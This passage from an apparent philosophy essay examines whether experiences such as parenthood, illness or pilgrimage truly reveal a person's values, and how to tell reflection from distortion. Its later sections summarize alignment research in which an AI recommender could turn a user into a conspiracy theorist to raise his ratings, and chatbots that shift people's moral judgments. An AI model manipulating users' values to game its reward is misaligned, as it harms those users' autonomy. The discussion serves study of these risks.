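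Other research also suggests that values affect who has children. Lindström, Guetto and Vignoli (2026), in *Value Change and the New Wave of Fertility Postponement in Western Europe*, examined survey answers from 33,642 women aged 20 to 39. Openness and conservation were strongly associated with whether a woman had had a child. Each woman was surveyed only once, so the data can't show how much of the difference in values existed before the birth. But attributing the whole gap between mothers and childless women to motherhood would probably exaggerate how much motherhood changes values.

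Parenthood has no clear effect on personality either. *Personality trait development during the transition to parenthood* found no evidence that first-time parents gained more in emotional stability, agreeableness or conscientiousness than people without children. Milfont, Poortinga and Sibley (2020), in *Does having children increase environmental concern?*, call parenthood a transformative experience but note that there is little evidence for the common idea that it makes people greener. A German study summarized by the science news service idw found that mothers' and fathers' environmental concerns differed. Zoch, one of the researchers, notes that a birth changes mothers' daily lives and careers more than fathers', which can make abstract worries about the future less prominent for a while.

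Views on gender roles do seem to change when people become parents. *A longitudinal dyadic analysis of gender ideology during the transition into parenthood* used data on British couples from 1991 to 2020 and found that wives moved toward more traditional views when they became mothers. The change was larger if their husbands held more traditional views and earned more than they did. Other analyses of British data suggest that the shift occurs mainly among people who held progressive views before the birth, and that it takes some time to appear, so a survey three months after the birth might miss it.

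If the effect of motherhood depends on whom a woman is married to, becoming a mother doesn't have the same result for every woman. It is also unclear what the British wives learned, because a woman who has cut her working hours would give the same answers whether she had learned how hard it is to combine a job with a baby or had come to accept an arrangement she never wanted.

The average changes are too small to support the claim that parenthood usually replaces a person's core preferences, but they can hide large changes in a few people. *An exploratory analysis of changes in work values among nurses* reports that values shift significantly in about 7 percent of people. Suppose that 7 percent of new parents moved two standard deviations toward conservation and nobody else moved. The average would rise by only 0.14 standard deviations, and even with perfect measurement the correlation between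 earlier and later scores would be about 0.89. Researchers would correctly report high stability and a small average change, despite the large changes in those parents.

The questionnaires may also be too general to detect the change in the childless woman. Their questions are about benevolence and self-direction, not about a particular child. If she had always thought it very important to care for the people close to her, she could give the same answers before and after the birth, yet give up a job for her daughter that she would have given up for nobody else. Parenthood is still a good example of how someone's values can change, but if the questionnaires do measure the relevant values, an AI that assumed a given woman's values would change this way would usually be wrong.

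### Serious illness

Healthy people often have to make decisions about the sick, for example when a health service chooses between treatments that prolong life and those that make it more comfortable. *Malignant cerebral glioma*, a study of brain tumor patients and their relatives, notes that some cancer patients consider chemotherapy with severe side effects and a small chance of success more worthwhile than medical staff or the general public do.

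Researchers at a London teaching hospital put this kind of question to 106 patients with newly diagnosed tumors, 100 of whom were able to complete the questionnaire. They also asked 100 matched people without cancer, 315 cancer doctors, and groups of general practitioners and cancer nurses. The patients had only just been referred for possible chemotherapy, and the nurses had seen far more of it than they had, so any difference in the patients' answers wasn't due to having learned what the treatment was like.

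The patients knew what it was like to have cancer. Healthy people may underestimate how much a small chance of survival would mean to them, in which case the diagnosis corrected that error. Or fear may have made the patients overvalue the treatment. The comparison doesn't show whose judgment an idealization procedure should follow. It also involves different people rather than the same people before and after they fell ill, although matching the groups reduces this problem.

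Illness may also affect values unrelated to medicine. The nurses study cites research in which people's work values changed after the onset of breast cancer. Someone who used to want a promotion might now want shorter hours, either because she sees more clearly what matters to her or because she is tired. Researchers would need to ask her again after she recovered. If her ambition had returned, tiredness would be the likelier explanation.

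### Experiences handed out by lottery

*Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* lists studies of value change after serious diagnoses, migration, a war and a military mission in Afghanistan. People don't end up in some of these situations by chance. Someone who emigrates may already have been more adventurous than her neighbors, and her values might have kept changing if she had stayed at home. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* describes a similar problem in a study of English police trainees, in which those who already considered a value important seemed more likely to develop it further in training. Comparing officers with civilians would then mix the effect of training with existing differences between people who want to join the police and people who don't.

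A lottery separates the effect of an experience from earlier differences between the people who have it and those who don't. If chance decides which applicants get the experience, the winners and losers will on average have the same earlier values, family backgrounds and reasons for applying. Any later difference too large to be luck must come from winning.

Winning isn't quite the same as having the experience, because some winners may stay at home and some losers may find another way to go. Economists correct for this by dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in participation:

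effect = (Y₁ − Y₀) / (P₁ − P₀).

Here Y₁ and Y₀ are the average answers of winners and losers, and P₁ and P₀ are the shares of each group who had the experience. Suppose 60 percent of winners and 52 percent of losers approve of women working, and 95 percent of winners and 15 percent of losers made the trip. If winning affected people only by sending them on the trip, then the trip raised approval by 8/0.8 = 10 percentage points among those who went because they won.

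Pakistan allocates visas for the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, by lottery. *Estimating the Impact of the Hajj* (Clingingsmith, Khwaja and Kremer, 2009) compared successful and unsuccessful applicants. In 2006, nearly 140,000 people applied for 80,000 visas. About six months after the pilgrims returned, a survey team interviewed 1,600 applicants, half of whom had won the lottery. These figures come from a news report reposted by CAIR, an American Muslim civil rights group.

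The pilgrims were 15 percent more likely than the other applicants to report keeping up the five daily prayers and other mainstream observances, and they reported giving up some local religious traditions. Clingingsmith and colleagues also found that the pilgrims believed more strongly in equality and harmony among ethnic groups and Islamic sects, and were more willing to accept women's education and employment. They also believed more strongly in peace and in equality among followers of different religions, and didn't become more hostile to non-Muslims.

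The study of Pakistani pilgrims by Clingingsmith and colleagues is strong evidence that a month-long experience can change people's moral views, and that the change can last at least half a year. It is weaker evidence about the experience test. Clingingsmith and colleagues think the likely cause was contact with pilgrims from around the world, rather than the new standing pilgrims have when they come home. But a man who meets Muslims from countries where many women work also learns a fact about those countries that someone could have told him in Pakistan. To find out what the journey added, researchers would need a third group who stayed at home and were told everything the pilgrims had learned that could be put into words.

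Everyone in the visa lottery had applied to go, so the results may not hold for people who would never choose the pilgrimage. Military drafts avoid part of this problem, since they also take people who would rather not serve. For most of the twentieth century, Argentina drafted young men by a lottery based on the last three digits of their national identity numbers. *The Long-Term Effect of Military Conscription on Personality and Beliefs* (Ertola Navajas, Lopez Villalba and colleagues, 2022) combined the draft records with a survey of 1,133 men born between 1958 and 1976. Those who had served were more likely to have a military mindset, and the effect was long-lasting. If an AI simulated an experience that a person had never sought, the draft would be a closer comparison than the pilgrimage.

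The lotteries show that each experience *caused* a change, but not whether it made anyone's values better. Perhaps the conscripts learned the worth of discipline from army life, or perhaps months of obeying orders simply made discipline feel normal. The same is true of the pilgrims and tolerance. Neither study therefore justifies approving of how the pilgrims changed while feeling uneasy about the conscripts, though many people will react that way. A bigger sample would give a more precise estimate of how much each group changed, but not of whether the change was an improvement.

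### Do people know how much they will change?

An idealization procedure may not be able to avoid these problems by asking people how they expect an experience to affect them. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) gives a reason to distrust their answers. In six studies with more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, participants reported having changed more over the past ten years than other participants expected to change over the next ten.

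In the study of values, 2,717 adults rated the importance of ten values from Schwartz's list. Some then rated them as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared each age group's predictions with the memories of people ten years older, so that 30-year-olds looking ahead and 40-year-olds looking back were describing the same decade of life. The younger group expected less change than the older group remembered. The gap narrowed with age but remained among people over fifty.

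In a smaller study of 170 people, those who thought about their current favorite band would pay an average of $129 for a ticket to see it in ten years. Those who thought about their favorite band of ten years ago would pay $80 to see it now.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that Quoidbach and colleagues never followed anyone to see whether their predictions came true. The people looking back may have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to rule this out with a separate survey that tested the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, actual change in that survey was 0.52, compared with 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change in their own data. This suggests that people remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little. But the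 two surveys used different questionnaires, and the comparison covered only personality, so the result for values still depends on memory.

Jarrett also points out that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose a man thinks he is equally likely to care one point more about tradition in ten years or one point less. His best guess is his present score, so he will appear to predict no change even though he is certain he will change. Quoidbach and colleagues avoided this problem by asking 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change as a person, and the gap remained. They didn't ask the equivalent question about values. As for the concerts, Jarrett notes that a fan can know that a former favorite band has since made bad albums, but nobody can know whether a current favorite will do so in the next ten years.

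In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) questioned the same 155 college students a year apart, and the same 203 graduating seniors in May and September of the year they graduated. Averaged over measures of personality, values and quiz performance, participants changed more than they had predicted by 0.72 standard deviations, which is a large effect. They also changed more than they remembered, by 0.51. Predicted and remembered change, which the 2013 study had compared, differed by only 0.18.

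Noise probably inflates the two larger figures. The measure of actual change compares answers from two different days, so careless or moody answers count as change. The measure of predicted change compares two answers from the same sitting, where mood affects both. The only measure that didn't fit the general pattern was a ten-item personality questionnaire, which was also much more consistent than the five-item version (two-week correlations of 0.92 and 0.80). One exception doesn't prove that noise explains the other results, but it is a reason to treat the 0.72 with caution.

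A longer study reached a different result, though it measured life satisfaction rather than values. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, used three surveys of 2,390 Americans, roughly nine years apart. They conclude that most people (64 percent of the sample) either predicted accurately or expected too much change. But more people expected too little change (36 percent) than too much (26 percent). Satisfaction may also be easier to forecast than values, since people know their circumstances will change even if they assume they themselves won't.

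Molouki and colleagues found a clearer bias in the *direction* people expected to change. On the five-item personality questionnaire, scored from 0 to 100, the students predicted that their scores on desirable traits would rise by an average of nearly 6 points over the year. The actual average change was close to zero, because about half improved by 13 points and the other half declined by 12. Even those who declined had expected to improve by almost 4 points. The pattern was similar for values. People therefore seem worst at foreseeing the changes they would least welcome, and those are the changes they would most want to know about before letting a simulated experience revise their values.

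## When experiences exclude each other and order matters

If people can't foresee how an experience would change them, an idealization procedure could have a simulated version of them go through it and observe the result. That might work for a year of night nursing. But a full-information account needs an advisor who can compare all the lives a person could lead, and leading one life can make it impossible to experience another as it would have been without the first.

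Sobel illustrates this with first kisses. A person has many possible first kisses, and a perfect forecast would cover all of them. But someone who has already had several can't experience another the way a person who had never kissed anyone would. Whole lives can interfere with each other too. A man who has farmed one valley since boyhood may love the work partly because no other life has tempted him. An advisor who tries his life after living as a surgeon and a jazz pianist can do the same work, but she can't feel about it as he does.

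### Informing the advisor

Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the full-information approach is unworkable because a person can evaluate some lives only by living them, and living one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews considers this the most serious objection in thirty years to subjectivism, the view that a person's own desires make things good for her.

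Suppose the childless woman's advisor learns about each life the woman could lead only by reading a long, accurate report on it. The reports leave out what living those lives is like, as Mary's books left out what red looks like. Harman's mysterious box suggests that reports can still establish that a life is good, but the advisor also has to rank the lives. The mother reports that nothing matters as much as her daughter, and the traveler she might have been reports that nothing matters as much as being free. Each judges by a standard she learned from her own life, and the advisor has no common scale for comparing their reports.

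If the advisor lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, her memories of earlier lives change how she experiences later ones. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, gives the example of someone whose possible lives all include 1963. The news of President Kennedy's assassination would affect her fully only in the first. Her mother's death would presumably also hurt less the fortieth time. Don Loeb worries that repetition could leave the advisor bored, bitter or indifferent. Only the first life would be just as the actual person would have experienced it, and living it again to check wouldn't help, because she would already know how it ended.

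An obvious repair is to erase the advisor's memory after each life and restore all the memories at the end, so that she can compare the lives. As Muehlhauser and crazy88 explain, Sobel considers this the most plausible way to give her the experience she needs, but he has two objections. The first is that remembering a life is different from living it. When the memories return, she sees each life from a point of view shaped by all the others, which may be so unlike her outlook at the time that she can't judge the life properly. Suppose she was a nun in one life and felt that God was present in the silent chapel, and in another she was a biologist who didn't believe in God. Afterwards she remembers the silence perfectly, but how much those years were worth may depend on whether she now thinks God was there, and she can't settle that by remembering.

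Sobel's other objection is that getting all those memories back might drive the advisor mad. Requiring her to stay sane may not help, because perhaps anyone similar enough to the woman to speak for her would go mad, and then nobody could be the advisor.

According to Shemmer, Sobel and Connie Rosati argue that to find the best way of experiencing an event, the advisor would have to compare how it seems from every point of view available to the person, and so occupy conflicting points of view at the same time. Shemmer thinks this argument succeeds against Railton's theory as it stands, but that the one version he considers coherent can avoid it.

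### Conflicting advice, and contempt

Even if one advisor could manage all this, starting the procedure at a different age might produce a different advisor, because people's outlooks change as they age. Campbell imagines Susan, who is fifty, and asks whether we should idealize her as she is now, as she was at twenty or as she was at five. Choosing the end of her life, when she will have the most experience, doesn't help because she could become many different old women.

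According to Muehlhauser and crazy88, the usual answers to this problem all have difficulties. Choosing the advice Susan would give at one particular moment looks arbitrary. Anyone who expects all the Susans to agree has to explain why. Combining their advice means deciding how much the twenty-year-old's wish for adventure counts against the fifty-year-old's wish for quiet, which is as hard as weighing one person's well-being against another's.

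Sobel also worries that an advisor who has known a nearly perfect existence might decide that the ordinary person would be better off dead. People imagining their lives after severe brain damage may make a similar mistake, because they compare those lives with their present ones and overlook what would still be good in them. Death may sometimes be the better option, but this advisor would recommend it because the ordinary life falls so far short of her own, even if that life was good. Requiring her to be kind would make the theory circular, as Shemmer pointed out about Railton's advisor.

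### An advisor with no character

Norlin (1995) divides Rosati's 1995 criticism of full-information accounts into two arguments. The first is about why anyone should listen to the advisor. For example, a woman who freely points out her friends' faults may lack the empathy her advisor needs to understand how this makes them feel. The advisor, having that empathy, wants her to be gentler. But if she lacks it, she may not care what an empathetic version of herself wants, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would like it.

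Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that the changes needed to make a person fully informed are beneficial. But he needs a standard for calling them beneficial, and the advisor's approval of her own empathy can't provide it, for the same reason that the brainwashed man's approval proved nothing. Beaulieu also counts people's ideals among their motivations. That helps his reply if the woman wishes she were kinder, but not if she is proud of being blunt.

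Rosati's second argument is that the advisor may be impossible. Someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is also choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to suppress, whereas choosing licorice ice cream over peach leaves a person's tastes unchanged. Ordinary people can fully appreciate either of these lives only if they are already a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so "chameleon-like", in Norlin's phrase, that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

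An advisor with a settled character will therefore misjudge some lives. If she has no character, she will understand all the lives but prefer none of them. Erasing her memory only postpones this problem, because she will still either have a character or lack one when her memories return.

Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that trying to imagine such an advisor leads to difficulties, not that one is impossible. He has a point, because people do sometimes judge between two characters they have had. A man who was a bully at fifteen and is gentle at forty can remember enjoying both lives and say which he prefers. But he judges as a gentle man, and at fifteen he might have answered differently.

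### Does the advisor have to be perfect?

Campbell tries to defend the idea of the advisor by giving her an easier task. She lives each life without remembering the others, as if in a dream that she recalls vividly on waking. She then compares the lives two at a time, as often as she likes. A life gets two points for each comparison it wins, one for a tie and none for a loss. This scoring can rank lives even when some differences are too small for her to notice. Suppose she can't separate life X from life Y, or Y from Z, but is sure that X is better than Z. Then X scores three points, Y two and Z one.

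Campbell admits that she couldn't fully share a sadist's pleasure and a philanthropist's at the same time. But nobody can fully appreciate chocolate and strawberry ice cream at the same time either, and people still know which they like better.

Campbell's method has a good chance of working because his advisor judges only how satisfying each life felt from the inside. He expects advisors who have lived the same lives to rank them roughly the same way, which would also deal with the problem of the many Susans. He doesn't ask which life the advisor would want the person to have. The most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, and the advisor could know this and still be horrified by it. If she ranked the lives by her values instead, her preferences could also be circular. She might prefer the convent to the laboratory, the laboratory to the stage, and the stage to the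 convent. Each life would then score two points, and the result would be a three-way tie.

*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* does not rely on the comparison. It holds that how good a life is for a person depends on how she feels about it while leading it, not on how she would have felt about it if she had never led it. Her preferences between two lives don't determine which is better for her. The theory therefore doesn't require one person to hold conflicting points of view. But the childless woman might be glad of her life with or without a child, so the theory still needs a way to compare how glad she would be in each life.

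Another option is to require less information. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts on which the person knows *everything* about her options. He thinks Rosati might accept an account based on all that the person is capable of knowing, which wouldn't need a chameleon. But what someone is capable of knowing can depend on what she has lived through. A woman might be able to learn what twenty years in a convent are like, or what twenty years on the stage are like, but not both. Either way she would know as much as she could, and the account doesn't specify which version of her to consult.

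Muehlhauser and crazy88 reply that a procedure used as *evidence* of someone's values needn't be perfect. CEV could, for example, pool the verdicts of many simulated versions of a person, so that nobody had to live every life. They admit that no version could compare her own life with all the others, so each might misjudge what was good about hers, and that the problem of the contemptuous advisor may remain. This defense seems reasonable if the errors are random, because many will cancel out, but weaker if people consistently overrate whatever life they have come to love.

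In 2009 Sobel still considered informed-desire theories the most plausible account of well-being, but he wrote that an idealization loses its rationale to the extent that it can't accurately forecast what the options would be like. An incomplete forecast can still correct many mistakes, including Fred's, but it gives the childless woman less reason to defer to the result.

### The same experiences in a different order

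Nobody needs ten thousand lives to run into this problem. Two experiences in one life are enough. In the earlier numerical example, nursing a dying parent (E) moved the weight a woman gives her own projects to 0.2, wherever it had been. Exhausting years of putting other people first (F) moved 0.2 to 0.5 but left 0.5 and 0.8 unchanged. Suppose she starts at 0.8:

- E, then F: 0.8 → 0.2 → 0.5
- F, then E: 0.8 → 0.8 → 0.2

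*Path dependence* means that a person's final values depend on the order in which arguments, facts and experiences arrive. For example, a woman might nurse her parent and also live through some exhausting years. If she nurses her parent first, she might become much more devoted to other people, and the exhausting years then lead her to take back some of her time. If the exhausting years come first, they might only confirm what she already thought, and nursing her parent then changes her mind.

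Arguments and facts don't remove the difference. Adding argument A and information I from the same example makes four operations, which can occur in 24 orders. Twelve end at 0.5 and twelve at 0.2, depending only on whether E comes before F. Neither A nor I changes either of these weights, so she could never learn from further reading that she had taken the wrong route.

Her starting weight makes no difference. A woman who began at 0.3 would also end at 0.5 if she had E and then F. Two people who started far apart could therefore come to agree completely just because they had the same experiences in the same order. Either of them would have ended at a different weight if the order had been reversed, yet an observer might take their agreement as a sign that both had found the right answer.

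Books and chance meetings can have the same effect as nursing a parent. A student who makes friends with a group of Stoics at nineteen may read every later novel about ambition as a warning. If she had read the novels first and moved to the capital, she might have found the Stoics merely resigned. She could read the same books and meet the same people in either order and end up valuing different things. Giving her idealized self unlimited time to read wouldn't solve this, because she would still have to read something first. Even the order of two short trolley cases affected philosophers' judgments.

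Erasing her memory between experiences would stop one from influencing the next. If her weight starts at 0.8 each time, E alone lowers it to 0.2 and F alone leaves it at 0.8. But she then has to get both memories back, and these two results don't determine what her weight would be after that. Their order may matter again if the memories return one at a time, and if they return together, she has an experience that no actual life contains.

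### Living with more than one answer

The simplest remedy is to run every order and average the final weights, which gives 0.35 in the example. None of the 24 orders ends at 0.35, which is halfway between the two weights they do end at. Although both of those weights pass the argument test, the average fails it, because Argument A would move it down to 0.2.

Averaging also requires someone to decide how much each order should count. Ten experiences can come in more than 3.6 million orders, many of which couldn't occur in a human life. If likely orders count for more, the result will partly reflect how people's lives usually go in her time and place.

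In Sobel's ice-cream test, varying the order makes sense because the tester wants to know how much someone likes a flavor, and the lingering taste of toothpaste can distort the result. With the woman's weight, it isn't clear that there is a true value for the order to distort. Averaging may get closer to the true value if there is one, but otherwise 0.35 is just a compromise between two weights she might have ended up with.

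A more cautious procedure would keep only the conclusions that hold under every order. Every order in the example ends at 0.5 or below, so 0.8 was too high under all of them. Suppose a promotion with long hours is worth taking only for someone whose weight is above 0.6. She should then turn it down under every order. But if a weekly evening class is worth keeping up only for someone whose weight is above 0.3, she should keep it under half the orders and drop it under the rest.

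CEV is similarly cautious, since it acts only where people's wishes largely agree. But if every order of experiences must lead to the same answer, one exception prevents agreement, so the procedure is likely to settle fewer questions as it includes more experiences. It also needs a default for the questions it leaves open, and the obvious one, what she wants now, relies on the values it was supposed to check.

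The last option is to accept that she has several sets of idealized values and none is more hers than the others. A ranking of lives can be useful even if it leaves some pairs unranked, just as "bald" is a useful word even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a bald man can have. The ranking can still rule out a lot. For example, hardly any plausible sequence of experiences would leave her wanting to torture cats.

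Accepting several answers seems the most honest of these remedies, because it doesn't imply more precision than the procedure has. But it is harder than the comparison with baldness suggests. Few decisions depend on whether a man with thinning hair counts as bald, whereas whether to have a child, or how much to give up for a dying parent, can shape a whole life. An AI acting for the woman would still have to decide what to do about the evening class. It could ask her to choose between 0.2 and 0.5, but she would choose using her present weight of 0.8, which all 24 orders would have changed.

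## Telling a test of values from a distortion of them

The operations in the last example, such as nursing a parent, could all plausibly teach the woman something, but the definition of a fixed point doesn't require operations to teach anything. A stroke, years of brainwashing or a hard enough blow to the head can change what anyone cares about. If S included such operations, no values would be stable, so the mere fact that something would change a value is not a criticism of it.

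A distortion is a change of values that should not count as a result of reflection. If a man stops wanting long prison sentences after he learns how little they deter crime, the change counts against his old view. It would not count against that view if it followed a frontal lobe injury, because it would then be evidence about brain injuries rather than prisons.

It is easier to tell a test from a distortion in arithmetic, because the answer doesn't depend on what people believe. An orator who convinces a crowd that two and two make five has misled them. Defenders of idealization can't appeal to an independent truth about punishment, so they need some other difference between the man's two changes.

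### A novel and a machine

In one thought experiment, a novel regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no false statements or logical errors. A woman who volunteers at a hospice learns that it would convert her too. If the procedure for idealizing her values has her read everything, her idealized self may be an egoist who thinks volunteering was a waste of time. That self would say the novel had opened her eyes, but the woman, before reading it, considers its effect a kind of brainwashing.

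Refusing to read the novel looks dogmatic, but knowing that it would convert her doesn't give her a reason to become an egoist now. She could ask for a summary of its argument. If the summary persuades her, she doesn't need the novel. If it doesn't, the novel would convert her through something besides its argument, which might be vivid imagining of the kind that would have helped the woman with the new kitchen, or a trick of style.

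A companion case replaces the novel with a machine that produces bliss. People who spend time in the machine come to regard being in it as the highest good, because it sends their brains such strong reward signals. These signals don't differ in kind from the ones that come from travel, good food or falling in love. A man who puts his friends and his work above pleasure knows that the machine would reverse his ranking. It might show him the value of something he has never tried, as a first taste of pineapple would, or it might addict him. Taking him out and waiting a few months wouldn't show which had happened, since people can go on wanting a drug, or cherishing a great pleasure, for years.

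### Addiction, dementia and psychedelics

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt contrasted an unwilling addict, who wishes he didn't want the drug, with a willing one, who is glad to want it. The unwilling addict's own attitudes give a reason to leave his craving out of his idealized values, but the willing addict's don't, and his willingness may itself be an effect of the drug.

Dementia raises a different problem, because it removes values without putting any pressure on them. Suppose a man who refused meat for fifty years now lives in a care home, sees other residents eating sausages and asks for one. Rebecca Dresser, who writes on medical law and ethics, holds that we should consider only the interests he can still have, so his old principle no longer affects what is good for him. Ronald Dworkin thought we should treat people who have lost their sense of their life as a whole according to their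 former convictions. Agnieszka Jaworska gives authority to the man's present attitudes as long as he can still value or care about things.

Another possibility is to ask whether he still understands his reasons for the value he lost. If he remembers why he refused meat and no longer finds the reasons convincing, he has changed his mind. If he can no longer understand them, he hasn't revised the value, and his old view remains his last considered judgment. This seems the most useful answer for idealization, because it explains why simulating brain damage would not test anyone's values. It also correctly counts the childless woman as having changed her mind, because as a mother she still understands why she valued independence, even though she now ranks it lower.

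Strong psychedelic experiences are harder to classify as a test or a distortion, because they can change people's outlook without impairing their understanding. Roland Griffiths and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University gave psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms, to 36 volunteers who had never taken a psychedelic. In their 2008 follow-up, fourteen months after the session, 58 percent ranked the session among the five most personally meaningful experiences of their lives.

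Taylor Lyons and Robin Carhart-Harris measured attitudes more directly in a 2018 study. A week after treatment with psilocybin, seven patients with severe depression felt more connected to nature and scored lower on authoritarianism, while seven untreated healthy people didn't change. Seven to twelve months later, the patients still felt closer to nature, but the fall in authoritarianism was small enough to be due to chance. The study was very small, and the patients knew what they had taken. Relief from depression could also change how someone feels about nature, even if the drug revealed nothing about nature itself.

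### Approval before and after

One way to separate tests from distortions is to count a change only if the person approved of it beforehand. This lets the hospice volunteer refuse the novel. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines a similar rule, under which an AI judges everything by a person's initial preferences. In its example, a therapy chatbot serves the initial preferences of its user, Charlie. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy ways of thinking at the start, the chatbot would encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

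The rule doesn't reliably protect the original preferences either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into a poet's life, which will make him hate being a poet.

Approval beforehand can also permit too much. Suppose someone offers a pacifist a million dollars for each pill he takes, and each pill makes him one percent more like a murderer. He might accept the first for the good he could do with the money. He would then mind the second slightly less, and he could approve of every step toward becoming someone he would originally have dreaded.

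A person's approval after their values have changed is even easier to obtain, as the brainwashed man showed. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI that can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would rate the first batch of conspiracy videos at −100, but once converted he would rate each further batch at +100. An AI that adds up his ratings as he gives them has a reason to convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead, while one that uses only his final preferences would convert him even if it looked only one step ahead.

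Real users also sometimes approve of influence that may be bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments or lead to actions at odds with the user's values. Severe cases were rare. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential to distort beliefs. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. Some people who sent messages that Claude had written for them later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". So people's judgment of a change can depend on how long afterward someone asks them.

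Requiring approval both before and after would exclude Bob's conversion. Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter version, on which an AI may act only if every self the person could become prefers the result to what would have happened without the AI. With π for the AI's behavior, π₀ for doing nothing, and U_θ for how a self with preferences θ rates the outcome, the condition is

U_θ(π) ≥ U_θ(π₀) for every reachable θ.

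In Bob's case, only doing nothing satisfies it, because his two possible selves want opposite things. The same would often be true in idealization. If the childless woman dreads becoming someone who puts a child first, no experience of motherhood could count against her ranking, however much it taught her. The weaker version, which counts only the views of her earlier and later selves, can still allow distortions. A girl who grew up in a cult may ask for deeper indoctrination and be grateful for it afterwards.

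Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either can lead to bad influence or is too cautious. They class CEV with rules that treat one set of preferences as correct. Such a rule works if that set really is correct, but choosing the set requires the kind of value judgment the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Would it have worked for any message?

Brainwashing would have made the man serve a different leader just as devotedly. Perhaps, then, a change in values is a distortion if the method that caused it could have produced devotion to anything.

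Recent experiments with AI illustrate this suspicion. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) instructed one version of a language model to argue from moral rules and another version of the same model to argue from consequences for overall well-being. Each of 124 participants discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one version. Afterwards, participants gave more weight to the kind of reasoning their version had used. Two weeks later, the groups still differed by 0.53 standard deviations in their attachment to rules and 0.73 in their attachment to good consequences.

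In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used a chatbot to move individual people's judgments in both directions. Their 53 participants rated how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale. The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Among the 26 people with complete results in both directions, the lenient ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and the strict ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Both changes lasted two weeks. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that chatted about other subjects. Even without persuasion, extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle, which is the direction the chatbot pushed, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation.

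Still, the criterion rules out too much. People love the town they grew up in and would have loved another town if they had grown up there. The childless woman would have loved whichever child she had. The study by Lyu and colleagues also does not show that its participants were tricked, because both moral theories have serious arguments behind them, and a reasonable person who hears only one side may well move toward it.

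The criterion also misses some distortions. The egoist novel may persuade readers only because it is about egoism, and the same techniques might not convert anyone to stamp collecting. If the novel distorts its readers' values, it does so partly through what it says.

### Being able to turn back

A lobotomy is objectionable partly because it damages the abilities a patient would need to reconsider it. Relatedly, Nora Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She judges legitimacy by how a change comes about, not by which values result. It depends largely on whether the person directs the process and could slow, stop or reverse it.

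She compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at concerts but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley, who had no opinion about jazz, watches the videos a recommendation system keeps suggesting and becomes obsessed. Daniel's change seems fine and Elsa's doesn't, while Finley's is somewhere in between.

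Daniel is what the philosopher Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), calls an aspirant, someone trying to acquire a value that they can't yet fully grasp. A student who takes a music course because she wants to love music can't act from a love she doesn't have yet. She may have to promise herself chocolate for staying awake through a symphony. But the chocolate isn't why she listens, and she sees needing it as a shortcoming. Callard says that aspirants act on *proleptic* reasons, which rest on a partial sense of a value that they expect to understand better later.

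This improves on asking for approval beforehand, which assumes the student can already judge what she is approving. It also doesn't rely on her being glad at the end, because she had a reason for each step when she took it. A woman who feels there may be something in parenthood she doesn't yet appreciate could approach it this way, perhaps by looking after a friend's baby first.

The childless woman in the earlier example has no such feeling, however, so we can't use aspiration to decide whether motherhood should count in her idealization. People can also aspire to bad things. A recruit to a violent gang might sense that the older members have a hardness he lacks, admire it and work for years to acquire it. He directs the process himself and could leave at any time.

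Being able to turn back isn't necessary either. Nobody can stop halfway through becoming a parent, but that doesn't make the change a distortion. Intact faculties also aren't enough, because the hospice volunteer could be as sharp after reading the novel as before.

### Being able to explain the change

Someone who has learned something can often say what she used to get wrong. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want AI systems to distinguish changes in values that people would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. Under one theory they draw on, a new value is an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one. Another involves finding a value that covers two conflicting ones. For example, a person torn between honesty and tact might come to see both as parts of respecting whoever she is talking to, and from that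 work out when each should come first.

This requires more than approval, because she has to say what her old value left out. It counts clearly in favor of the man who changed his mind about prison sentences. But the converted volunteer could also say that she had cared about everyone's happiness except her own, which sounds like an omission that needed correcting. DePaul's point about corruption also applies here, since the prison guard could explain in detail how naive he used to be.

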